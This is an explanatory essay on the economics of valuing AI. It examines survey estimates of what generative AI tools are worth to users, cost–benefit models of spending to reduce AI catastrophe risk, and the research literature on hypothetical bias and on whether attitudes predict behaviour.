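mean WTA = ∫ [1 − Λ(α + β ln *p*)] d*p*, from *p* = 0 to *p* = 500.

A user who would refuse everything up to $80 adds $80 to this area before dividing by the number of users, so the area is an average. It came to $124.50. The researchers then multiplied:

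$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion.

The number of users comes from a separate survey, which found that 56% of adults used generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total value had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

Even if the $172 billion is exactly right, it is the value of having AI tools compared with having none. If a safety test delays a new model by three months, people still have the old one, and the survey did not measure how much they would lose from the delay. The figure is also not a forecast of sales, since a person who wants $11 to give up a free tool may not pay $11 to keep it.

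### Why the total depends on a few users

The mean is nearly eleven times the median. If the researchers had multiplied the median instead, the total would have been about $16 billion. That is close to the $14.2 billion they cite as the industry's worldwide revenue from consumers, so their conclusion that users gain far more than companies earn depends on using the mean.

The researchers were right in principle to use the mean, because a total has to count people who value the tools highly. But a mean this far above the median depends heavily on people whose valuations the survey barely observed. About 270 people saw each price, and 12% of them, roughly 33 people, refused $500. The survey shows only that their WTA is above $500, so the researchers capped everyone's valuation of a month of AI at that amount.

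The published mean and median are enough to calculate how much the $500 cap matters. A logit curve with a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 when capped at $500 must have a β of about 0.41. The same curve gives very different totals with other caps.

| Highest value counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the study's cap) | $125 | $172 billion |
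| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |
| $5,000 | $589 | $815 billion |

Raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 adds 62% to the total, even with the same survey answers. With no cap, the mean is infinite, because the share of users who refuse falls roughly in proportion to 1/*p*^0.41 at high prices, and the area under such a curve is finite only if the exponent is above 1. A chatbot can't be worth an infinite amount to its users, so the curve must be wrong somewhere above the prices that the survey tested. It already fits poorly at $500, the top of that range, where it implies that about 18% of users would refuse, compared with the 12% who did.

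The cap is conservative, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say, if everyone who refused had considered the offer carefully. But some people may refuse because they don't believe the offer or aren't reading carefully. Each 1% of users who refuse every sum up to $500 adds $5 to the mean and about $7 billion to the total, whatever their reason. The paper's main text also describes the question as being about giving up "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in its appendix uses "any AI tool", which a hurried respondent could take to mean just one.

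The respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Using an outside survey to count AI users keeps the panel from inflating their number, but panel members may still use chatbots more than other AI users do. If so, the average WTA is too high, because frequency of use was its strongest predictor. Regular users' median was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users.

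A quick way to check such a figure is to compare the mean with the median. If they are close, the choice of cap and curve usually matters little. If the mean is ten times the median, a report should give both and show the total under more than one cap.

### Hypothetical and enforced offers

Nobody in the AI survey received money or lost access to a chatbot, but earlier research on Facebook did enforce some choices. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, 2018) included experiments in which participants had to give up Facebook to receive their compensation. The median user needed about $48 to go without it for a month. For *How much is social media worth?*, two teams of researchers held auctions in which users bid the payment they would need to stop using Facebook. The winner's payment in such auctions depends on someone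 else's bid, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

Evidence from Facebook suggests that the hypothetical AI figure may be too low. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, randomly assigned people to real or hypothetical offers for giving up Facebook for a week. The median amount people would accept was $4.94 when the offer was hypothetical and $15.61 when it was real. Part of the difference came from the hassle of enforcement, because participants facing real offers expected to deactivate their accounts and let the researcher monitor them. Lee estimated this effect by comparing two groups that were both given a reward for careful answers and a warning about hypothetical bias. The median was $11.58 in the group that heard nothing about monitoring and $15.00 in the group that had to imagine it.

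In another of Lee's experiments, 61% of people said they would donate $5 of their earnings to children with cancer, but only 30% did so when the money was real. In both experiments, people agreed to hypothetical offers more readily than to real ones. This makes willingness to pay (WTP) look too high, because people agree too readily to a cost, and willingness to accept (WTA) look too low, because they agree too readily to a small payment. The $172 billion could therefore be an underestimate, although a result about one week of Facebook is weak evidence about a month without AI.

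Researchers can run the same test on AI. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants tried four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least the cost of providing it got access at that price, and the rest got nothing. Because a bid could not change the price, participants did best by stating their true maximum. An AI company could also offer to pay a random group of its customers to stop using its tools. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used deactivation offers like this in a sample of 53,083 Facebook users.

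### Payment to lose something and payment to gain it

If the researchers had asked users what they would pay to keep AI tools, the total would probably have been much smaller. In 2002 the economists John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that the amount people would accept to give something up (WTA) was on average about seven times what they would pay for it (WTP). The gap was widest for things people do not normally buy, such as clean air or safety.

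Limited incomes explain some of this gap, and people may reasonably demand a great deal for something they cannot replace. But the gap also appears with real money and cheap, replaceable goods. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The median was $7.12. Students without a mug would pay a median of $2.87 for one. A third group, also without mugs, chose between receiving a mug and various sums of money, and valued the mug at $3.12. This group and the owners faced the same choice, to leave with a mug or with cash, so the difference between their valuations must have come from ownership.

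Brynjolfsson and colleagues used willingness to accept (WTA), the standard measure for something people already have, as they do AI tools. Comparing their figure with a benefit measured by willingness to pay (WTP) biases the result. Suppose a rule makes AI tools safer but less useful. If an analyst values the lost usefulness by WTA and the extra safety by WTP, the rule will look worse than if both were measured the same way. A campaigner could bias the comparison in the rule's favor by valuing the lost usefulness by WTP and asking how much compensation people would demand to live with the risk.

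A survey can't settle whether people already have a right to safety or should pay for it, because that is a political question. Anyone comparing two money figures should at least check that they use the same measure, and ask for both measures if the choice between them changes the conclusion.

### What economists have used in place of a survey on AI risk

No published survey appears to ask a representative sample what they would pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely. The proposals that Lundgren and Tallberg tested, for instance, had no price. The dollar figures in circulation come from calculations instead.

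The best-known check starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 10,000 workers each demand an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they receive $10 million for one expected death. Estimates for the United States come largely from such wage differences, so they are mostly based on revealed preference. Government agencies use a figure of about $10 million.

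Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applies the $10 million value of a life to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person (about $85,000). Jones notes that the $100,000 protects all of a person's remaining years, so it shouldn't be compared with one year's income. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income each year could be justified.

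How much a country should actually spend also depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's model, the share of income *s* that goes to reducing the risk satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If *v* is 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000 of consumption a year), δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income. Jones regards these inputs as cautious. A fuller version of the model assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national output a year for a decade.

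The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. At 0.5%, the best level of spending is 8.3% of output. At 0.1% it is zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The average result was 8.1% of output, but a third of the simulations gave zero. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, such as a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%, so they don't show how likely spending is to be worthwhile.

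The calculation reflects public opinion less than the phrase "willingness to pay" suggests. Nobody asked the public about AI, and the $10 million comes from the wages of workers who faced risks far below 1%. Most people could not pay $100,000 at once, so the figure can't describe what they would actually pay when the risk is this large. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones now recommends spending at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year, which is nearly $2,400 for each of the country's 131 million households. Jones may be right that the money would be well spent, but the number comes from an argument about what people should want, given certain assumptions, and is not evidence that they would vote for it.

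Other models give even larger figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an ideal planner acting for the whole population would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Research in another field shows that models and surveys can differ widely. *How Costly Are Business Cycle Volatility and Inflation?* (2025) reports that households in 13 countries said they would sacrifice 5–6% of their lifetime consumption to end economic booms and slumps, much more than traditional models imply. They would also give up about 5% to bring inflation to the rate they wanted. A survey on AI risk might likewise produce an answer of around 5%, and it would be hard to tell whether people were valuing AI safety or giving the answer they would give about any serious national problem.

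### A survey on gun violence as a model

*Valuing the benefits of reducing firearm violence in the United States* (Cook, Jeuland and Ludwig, 2025) comes closer to what a survey on AI risk would need. In the summer of 2022, the researchers added questions to an AP-NORC survey and got answers from 660 people in a probability-based panel. Each respondent read about a package of state policies that would reduce gun violence by either 20% or 40%, with the percentage assigned at random. The researchers also reminded respondents that their budgets were limited, listed reasons for voting either way, and checked that respondents had understood.

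The survey then asked respondents whether they would vote for the package if it raised their taxes by $75, $200, $500 or $1,200 a year. It asked those who said yes the same question at double the amount, and those who said no at half. The second question narrows down each person's willingness to pay, but the first price may influence the second answer.

Households would pay an average of $744 a year for a 20% reduction, or $97.6 billion across all households. The median was much lower, at $364, and Cook and colleagues warn that a real referendum at the average price would lose. The average is therefore the figure to use for estimating the total benefit, and the median for judging what flat tax could pass. A tax that rose with income could raise the same sum with more support, since richer households were willing to pay more.

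The researchers could also compare their result with a separate team's estimate of the cost of gun injuries, which came mainly from multiplying deaths by the value of a statistical life. By that method, a 20% reduction would save $47.2 billion, about half the survey figure. Cook and colleagues attribute the difference to fear and to what people do to avoid danger, such as moving house, neither of which a count of victims includes. That explanation is reasonable, but hypothetical bias could also have doubled the survey figure, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

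Researchers could ask people to vote in the same way on a programme of independent safety tests for advanced AI. Half of the sample would read that the tests would prevent 20% of serious AI-enabled frauds, and the other half would read 40%. This would be feasible for harms that already happen, because researchers could tell people how common they are.

It is much harder to put a money value on preventing an AI catastrophe. People know roughly what gun violence is like, but experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Respondents who read that a programme will cut the risk from 2% to 1% may ignore both numbers and answer according to their own beliefs. Researchers would have to ask them what risk they had in mind and whether they thought the programme would work. Otherwise a low figure could mean that people don't value safety, that they think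 the danger is imaginary, or that they don't trust the government to reduce it.

### When people pay the same for more

A 40% reduction in gun violence should be worth a good deal more to people than a 20% reduction. In the gun survey, the average amount people would pay for the 40% reduction was $891, only 20% more than for the smaller one. Economists call answers insensitive to scope when people would pay about the same for very different amounts of a benefit. Cook and colleagues' respondents were not completely insensitive, since the larger reduction won significantly more votes. But an analyst who valued a 40% reduction by doubling the figure for a 20% reduction would get $195 billion, while the survey's answers about a 40% reduction imply $117 billion.

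*The value of safety or the value of the good?* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 2,667 Swedish respondents stated what they would pay for measures to protect cyclists and pedestrians. Half of them read that each measure would reduce the risk of an accident by 10%, and the other half read 50%, but the difference had no detectable effect on what they would pay. The order of the questions did have an effect, and people offered about 10 kronor a month less for the fourth measure they saw than for the first. They also offered much less for a phone app than for better lighting, even when the stated reduction in risk was the same. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues suggest that people may have valued the lighting itself, or not believed that an app would work.

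People may have good reasons to pay less than double for double the benefit. The second half of an improvement can matter less than the first, and paying for it leaves less money for other things. Neither reason explains why someone who would pay a few dollars a month for some protection would pay nothing extra for five times as much. Kahneman and Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people in such surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of supporting a cause, which doesn't depend much on how large the benefit is. If so, their answers are decent evidence that they support the cause, but a finance ministry can't use them to decide how much of the benefit to pay for.

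Very small probabilities make this worse. If someone would pay $50 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the implied value of a statistical life is $500,000. If they would also pay $50 for a reduction of 1 in a million, it is $50 million. Most people struggle to grasp the difference between these risks, so the researcher's choice of probability can largely determine the result. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues tried to make the risk easier to understand by describing a town of 10,000 people where serious accidents would fall from 20 a year to 10. Their respondents still ignored the size of the reduction, and there is no such count of past cases for an AI catastrophe.

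When the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner assessed the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, he suggested valuing each life at just $50,000 because the risk was so remote. He argued that people's willingness to pay to avoid a risk falls faster than its probability does. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which recounts his argument, objects that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was, and that cost–benefit analysis is meant partly to protect decisions from people's confusion about small numbers.

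For a programme that lowers every American's risk of death by one in a million, a value of $10 million per life gives a total benefit of about $3.4 billion, while Posner's value gives $17 million. The objection seems right if the aim is to decide what is worth doing. But an analyst who accepts it is no longer measuring what people would pay for that particular reduction in risk, and should say so.

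### The dispute after the Exxon Valdez

Economists argued over most of these problems in the early 1990s, with billions of dollars at stake. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the state of Alaska hired a team that included the economist Richard Carson to estimate what Americans would pay to prevent another one. The team estimated that the median household would make a one-time payment of about $30, and used the median to keep the total cautious. Multiplying that figure by the number of households gave $2.8 billion.

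Exxon funded research that cast doubt on willingness-to-pay surveys. In the most famous example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to stop birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Defenders of such surveys replied that the questionnaire had also described these numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which made them sound alike.

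NOAA, the federal agency assessing the damage, convened a panel chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. In 1993 the panel concluded that a well-run contingent valuation survey could give courts a reliable starting point for assessing damage, including lost non-use value. The panel set strict conditions and put the burden of proof on whoever ran the survey. It would treat a survey as unreliable if respondents' answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage. Its main recommendations are still a useful checklist.

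| NOAA panel's advice | AI tools, 2026 | Gun violence, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for WTP, the more cautious measure | WTA | WTP |
| Ask for a vote on a policy and a tax | Private cash offer | Vote on a policy and a tax |
| Use a probability sample | Opt-in panel | Probability-based panel |
| Interview people in person | Online | Online, with a few by phone |
| Remind people of their budgets | No | Yes |
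| Test whether the size of the benefit matters | No | Yes, 20% against 40% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI study, because the panel was thinking of public goods such as coastlines, and a vote would be an odd way to measure what a personal chatbot is worth to its user. But the comparison does show why researchers should not apply the study's method unchanged to AI safety, which is a public good.

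Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, two economists who had taken part in the Exxon-funded research, rejected the panel's conclusion. In a 1994 article, they argued that having some number is not better than having none. They claimed that people have no existing value for a distant coastline and make up an answer on the spot, based on how they feel about the cause. Their main evidence was that survey answers fail to add up. What people would pay for one improvement, plus what they would pay for a second once they have the first, should equal what they would pay for both together, but in surveys the separate amounts usually total more. Diamond and Hausman would have left such decisions to experts and legislators.

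Carson replied in 2012 that most studies that test for scope find that people will pay more for a larger amount of a good, and that the well-known failures to find this came largely from poor questionnaires. Carson also stressed that a number is still needed if the survey is rejected. If a cost–benefit analysis leaves out the value of a coastline, it treats that value as zero. In the same journal issue, Hausman called the method hopeless, citing hypothetical bias, the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, and insensitivity to scope.

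Carson is persuasive about the harm of leaving things out, and that applies to AI, where a rule's cost to companies is easier to count than the accidents it prevents. But a scope test is easier to pass than it sounds. The gun survey passed even though its answers rose by only a fifth when the benefit doubled. Both a critic and a defender can cite that result as support.

A rough figure is enough for many decisions. A testing programme that costs $1.5 billion a year comes to about $11 per household. If a survey as careful as the one on gun violence found an average willingness to pay of $60, the programme would be worth its cost even if people had overstated it fivefold. The $60 figure would be less reassuring if respondents offered the same amount for a programme a tenth as effective, so the survey should present that version to a random part of the sample.

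## Estimating how far hypothetical answers overstate real payments

In most experiments, people overstate what they would pay by much less than a factor of five, but in a few they have overstated it by a factor of ten or more. Anyone who corrects a survey figure has to judge how large the overstatement is in that survey. Economists have studied this problem since 1972, when Peter Bohm published a comparison of hypothetical and actual payments.

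### The basic experiment

Researchers describe the same good in the same words to two groups. One group says what they would pay, knowing that nobody will collect the money, and the other group actually pays. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, any large difference between the average amounts must come from the payment being real.

*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which Brown and Taylor asked people to give money to protect rainforest land. Women said they would give $27.97 on average, and men said $72.22. Actual gifts averaged $3.23 for women and $6.14 for men, so women overstated their giving by a factor of 8.7 and men by a factor of 11.8. At the other extreme, a 1987 survey about pints of strawberries gave values consistent with what people paid when they could buy some, although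 other economists re-examined the data and estimated an average overstatement of 58%.

For the paying group, researchers need a method in which people do best by bidding the most they are willing to pay, as in *PRISM-X*. They can use a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, or a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, in which anyone who bids at least a randomly drawn price must buy at that price.

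These methods work for things that researchers can hand over to one person. Nobody can sell a protected rainforest that way, so experiments on public goods often ask for donations. Someone who values the rainforest at $50 may still give nothing and hope that others will pay. The real payment then understates the rainforest's value to that person, and the ratio exaggerates the bias. A compulsory tax would prevent this free riding, but only three of the 159 comparisons that Kanya and colleagues collected used taxes. The average ratio was 4.53 for donations and 2.83 for fees.

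### Seven reviews

In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many earlier studies, and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. "A factor of two or three" became the usual summary. Murphy, Allen and colleagues applied stricter rules in their 2005 paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. Of the 59 studies they found, they kept only the 28 that measured willingness to pay (WTP) in money and used the same method for the hypothetical and the real values.

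Foster and Burrows assembled a larger collection in 2017. Penn and Hu (2018) screened more than 500 articles, some unpublished, to find studies for *Understanding hypothetical bias*. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covers only private goods, which one person buys and uses. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) added newer studies to those in the early reviews for *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, and accounted for how results from the same study tend to be similar.

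| Review | Studies | Comparisons | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet, 2001 | 29 | 58 | Mean ratio about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2005 | 28 | 83 | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Foster and Burrows, 2017 | 78 | 432 | More bias for private goods |
| Penn and Hu, 2018 | 131 | 908 | More bias for public goods |
| Kanya and colleagues, 2019 | 50 | 159 | Mean 3.2, weighted mean 1.79 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020 | 77 | 115 | Average 1.21, private goods only |
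| Atozou and colleagues, 2020 | 87 | 462 | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |

Several of these reviews include many of the same experiments, so their agreement that people overstate what they would pay is weaker evidence than it looks. Their averages differ partly because the researchers calculated them differently. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme values less influence. Ratios of 1, 1 and 8 have an ordinary mean of 3.3, but a mean of 2 by this method. Schmidt and Bijmolt also left out two extreme results, including one in which people said they would pay $109 but paid $12.

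Kanya and colleagues' simple mean ratio of 3.2 fell to 1.79 when they gave precise studies more weight and dropped those that did not report their precision. The range around that figure, 1.56 to 2.04, shows how uncertain the average is, and the ratio for any one survey can lie far outside it. They estimated that about 97% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, but they could not identify which differences were responsible.

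### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

In Atozou and colleagues' collection, the 291 comparisons that used no technique for reducing hypothetical bias had a mean ratio of 2.52 and a median of 1.58. The other 171 used a technique such as warning respondents about overstatement or asking how sure they were, and had a mean ratio of 1.42 and a median of 1.08. Across all the comparisons, 90% of the ratios were below 4.02 for public goods and 3.69 for private goods.

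The mean is higher than the median because the ratio of stated to actual payment cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. If people say they would pay $5 but actually pay 20 cents, the ratio is 25, and no single understatement can offset that. The ratios in Murphy and colleagues' review ranged from 0.76 to 25.08. The ten highest averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Seven in ten of the 83 ratios were below 2.

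A few enormous overstatements raise the average to "a factor of two or three", so a typical survey overstates real payments by less than that. The enormous overstatements still matter, because Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that would let a reader recognise in advance which surveys will produce them.

### Correcting a figure of $100

Suppose an uncorrected survey finds that the average household would pay $100 a year for an AI safety programme.

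| Assumed ratio | Where it comes from | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | Median of uncorrected comparisons | $63 |
| 2.52 | Mean of uncorrected comparisons | $40 |
| 4.02 | 90% of public-good ratios are lower | $25 |

The $25 is not a worst case, because one in ten public-good ratios was higher than 4.02. These ratios include some from corrected surveys, so the share above 4.02 is probably larger among uncorrected ones.

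A testing programme that costs $11 per household would be worth its cost at all three values. If the survey had found $30 instead of $100, the corrected values would be $19, $12 and $7, and the programme would cost more than the lowest of them. Dividing the survey figure by the cost gives the largest factor by which answers could overstate real payments while the policy remained worth its cost. This is often more useful than a single corrected number.

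Dividing by the mean ratio gives too low a best guess of the real value. Suppose a survey's hypothetical answer is $100, and its ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The real value is then either $100 or $25, which averages $62.50, but dividing $100 by the mean ratio of 2.5 gives only $40. In Murphy and colleagues' data, dividing $100 by the mean ratio of 2.60 gives $38, while correcting for the ten extreme cases and the other 73 separately, and then averaging, gives about $58.

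Hypothetical answers are often about twice as high as real payments, so hypothetical bias could explain the whole gap between the gun-violence survey's estimate and the lower estimate based mostly on deaths.

In January 1994 the US agency NOAA published draft rules for assessing damage from oil spills, under which assessors would divide survey values by two unless they had evidence for a different correction. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching government making polluters pay*, the agency wanted assessors to choose survey designs that would understate the damage rather than overstate it. NOAA published a new draft in August 1995. Copple (1995), in *NOAA's Latest Attempt at Natural Resource Damages Regulation*, concluded that this version avoided the dispute over how to value damage. NOAA (1996) issued the final rule the following January, but the halving correction comes from the 1994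 draft.

Dividing hypothetical answers by two is a reasonable rough correction, since two lies between the median and mean overstatement in uncorrected surveys. But halving would have corrected too far in about 70% of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons and much too little in the worst ones. Preferring low figures also made more sense for oil spills than it would for AI rules. A court ordering a company to pay may reasonably err on the low side, but a regulator deciding whether to require safety tests has less reason to, because undervaluing safety means rejecting some worthwhile rules.

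Some economists object to scaling answers down at all. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) describe two opposed views: that people answer surveys with their own interests in mind, and may even answer truthfully, or that survey questions are merely hypothetical. Scaling all answers down by a fixed factor fits the second view, but is harder to justify when respondents believe that a government will act on their answers.

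### Public goods and publication bias

Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, because nobody could supply it to some people and withhold it from their neighbours. It would therefore help to know whether hypothetical answers overstate real payments by more for public goods than for private ones, but reviews have produced conflicting results. List and Gallet found a larger overstatement for public goods, as did Penn and Hu, while Foster and Burrows found a larger one for private goods. Murphy and colleagues got different results depending on which other factors they controlled for, and Atozou and colleagues found no significant difference.

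Kanya and colleagues' simple averages put hypothetical payments at 4.92 times real ones for public goods and 2.49 times for private goods. But Atozou and colleagues' median ratios are almost identical, at 1.39 and 1.41. A few very high ratios for public goods would explain both results, and free riding on donations could have produced some of them. The effect of the type of good is also hard to separate from the effect of the method, since researchers use Vickrey auctions only for private goods. People probably exaggerate no more in a typical survey about a public good than in one about a private good, but very large errors may be more likely for public goods.

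Publication bias could affect all of these figures. If journals prefer striking results, they will publish more of the small studies that happened to find a large gap, and the published average will be too high. Kanya and colleagues found signs of this when they plotted each result against its precision. Schmidt and Bijmolt, who drew about a fifth of their comparisons from unpublished work, found no such signs. The bias could also run the other way, because some researchers may prefer a small gap, which supports a survey method they use.

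### Why the ratios do not apply to percentages

The ratio of hypothetical to real payments can't be used to correct the share of people who hold an opinion. Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Dividing both figures by 1.58 would give 42% and 8%, leaving half the country with no position. The payment experiments give no reason to lower either percentage, because the poll did not ask anyone to pay.

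Even when a question mentions a price, the ratio of stated to real payments is not enough to tell how many people would change their answer. Suppose every resident of a town says that a park is worth $40 a year but would really pay only $20, a ratio of 2. A yearly tax of $10 would get everyone's support in both a survey and a real vote, while a tax of $30 would get everyone's support in the survey and no one's in the real vote.

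For this reason, Murphy and colleagues set aside 13 studies that reported only the percentage of people who said yes. Kanya and colleagues analysed such studies separately and found that the odds of a yes were 2.37 times as high when the payment was hypothetical. If 60% of people say they would pay $50 for something, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by 2.37 gives odds of 0.63, so about 39% would really pay. This is a fair first guess for a purchase or a donation, but not for a poll about a law when the question mentions no cost. The natural test of such a poll is a binding vote.

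### When the question is about compensation

Surveys of willingness to accept (WTA) have a reputation for extreme bias, with people demanding far more than they would really take. Much of that reputation comes from one study. Murphy and colleagues traced List and Gallet's WTA result to two values from a 1987 experiment, which were at least 17 times the average of the others. That experiment also used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones, so the difference in method may have caused part of the gap.

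Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, gathered 86 comparisons from 21 studies and likewise concluded that a single study had created the impression of extreme bias. Most of the comparisons showed either no bias or less than is usual for willingness to pay. They then ran a field experiment on how much people would accept for a container of honey, and found no significant difference between hypothetical and real answers.

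Hypothetical answers can also understate real amounts. The goose hunters in the 1979 experiment asked for too much, but the median amount that Lee's Facebook users would accept was only about a third as high for hypothetical offers as for real ones. People may hold out for a high price, as they would when bargaining, or agree too easily to a low one. No single deflator can correct for both. Dividing the $172 billion estimate of what AI tools are worth to their users by 2.11 would be a mistake, because the estimate measures WTA and may already be too low.

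Hypothetical bias is separate from the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues, 2020) reports that this gap appears in both real and hypothetical studies.

### Whether the ratios carry over to AI

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary things and small amounts. Kanya and colleagues' comparisons include mosquito nets, spectacles, sunglasses, art prints and a chocolate bar. Half of the hypothetical values in Murphy and colleagues' data were $7.18 or less. In Atozou and colleagues' collection, 46% of the comparisons used only students and 49% took place in a laboratory. A survey on AI risk, by contrast, might ask adults about a tax of several hundred dollars a year in return for a small reduction in a danger that nobody has experienced.

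Larger amounts may mean more bias. Murphy and colleagues fitted this equation to their data, where *H* is the hypothetical value and *R* the real one:

ln *R* = 0.199 + 0.498 ln *H* + 0.046 (ln *H*)²

For a hypothetical value of $7.18, it predicts a real payment of $3.89, a ratio of 1.84. For $100, it predicts about $32, a ratio of 3.1. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because if a group happens to give inflated answers, its hypothetical value and its ratio both rise. The two will therefore be correlated even if the price of the good has no effect. Schmidt and Bijmolt used the real value instead and found that the bias grew by only about 0.02% per dollar, a result that was not quite statistically significant.

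The effect of unfamiliarity is less clear. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected people to exaggerate more about innovations than about established products, but found no difference. They did find more bias for specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to find and compare. Their model predicts that people asked directly what they would pay will overstate it by 28% for specialty goods and 9% for everyday convenience goods. Murphy and colleagues note that people who are very uncertain often overstate more, which is a concern for surveys about AI risk, where even experts' estimates differ widely.

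The effect of relying heavily on students is unclear. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, Schmidt and Bijmolt found less, and Atozou and colleagues found no significant difference. Unlike many of these experiments, a well-designed AI survey could ask people to vote on a tax that everyone would have to pay, which would remove the temptation to free ride. Atozou and colleagues also found weak evidence that referendum questions produce less bias.

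A survey about AI risk seems more likely to have a high ratio than a survey about sunglasses, but we cannot tell from these studies how high. An analyst can use $63, $40 and $25 to test whether a conclusion depends on the correction, but should not present any of them as what households would really pay. The ratios do not affect Jones's estimate of what the United States should spend on AI risk, because it does not rest on a survey about AI.

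Researchers would struggle to test directly how far people overstate what they would pay for a smaller chance of an AI catastrophe, because they cannot sell participants that reduction in risk as they could sell them a juicer. They could ask for real donations to AI safety research, but the amounts would depend on how much people trusted the recipient and how much they expected others to give, as well as on how much they valued safety.

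AI products are much easier to test. The *PRISM-X* researchers collected binding bids for subscriptions to AI assistants. A company could do the same for its own product and ask another random group the same question without the obligation to pay. The ratio between the two groups' bids would show how far hypothetical answers overstate real payments for that product. A company that cannot run such a test might start from Schmidt and Bijmolt's average overstatement of 21%, and expect about ten percentage points more if it uses a choice experiment rather than a direct question, although Penn and Hu associate choice experiments with less bias. Neither figure predicts how many subscriptions the company would sell because, as with the park, even a small average overstatement can greatly inflate the expected number of buyers if many people's true limit is just below the price.

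## Judging whether attitudes to AI predict behaviour

Most AI polls ask people for their opinions, not how much they would pay for something, so forecasters can't predict behaviour by correcting a stated payment. Their forecasts depend instead on how closely people's actions match their opinions. Psychologists have studied this since the 1930s and have found that the match depends largely on whether the question and the action concern the same thing.

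### Ninety years of research

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, but only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

LaPiere's study is weak evidence that attitudes do not guide behaviour, though many psychologists took it as proof. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, point out that whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who had served the couple. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have misunderstood LaPiere, who was criticising the questionnaire. On their reading, the study shows that a written answer may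 not measure how someone tends to act.

Later researchers measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. In 1937 Stephen Corey asked students what they thought of cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had virtually no correlation with whether they cheated. By the late 1960s at least 45 such studies had appeared. Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence in 1969 and found that correlations between attitudes and actions were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. He doubted that people had stable attitudes at all.

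Attitudes predict behaviour better than Wicker concluded. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between the two. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, found an average of 0.30 across 426 studies that measured the attitude first and the behaviour later.

A correlation between attitude and behaviour is easier to judge when converted into a share of people. Suppose half of a group favours doing something and half of the group does it. If the correlation is *r*, the share of people whose action matches their attitude is (1 + *r*)/2, compared with the half who would match by chance.

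| What predicts the action | Correlation | Matches per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (coin toss) | 0 | 50 |
| Attitude, Conner and Norman's average | 0.30 | 65 |
| Attitude, Kraus's average | 0.38 | 69 |
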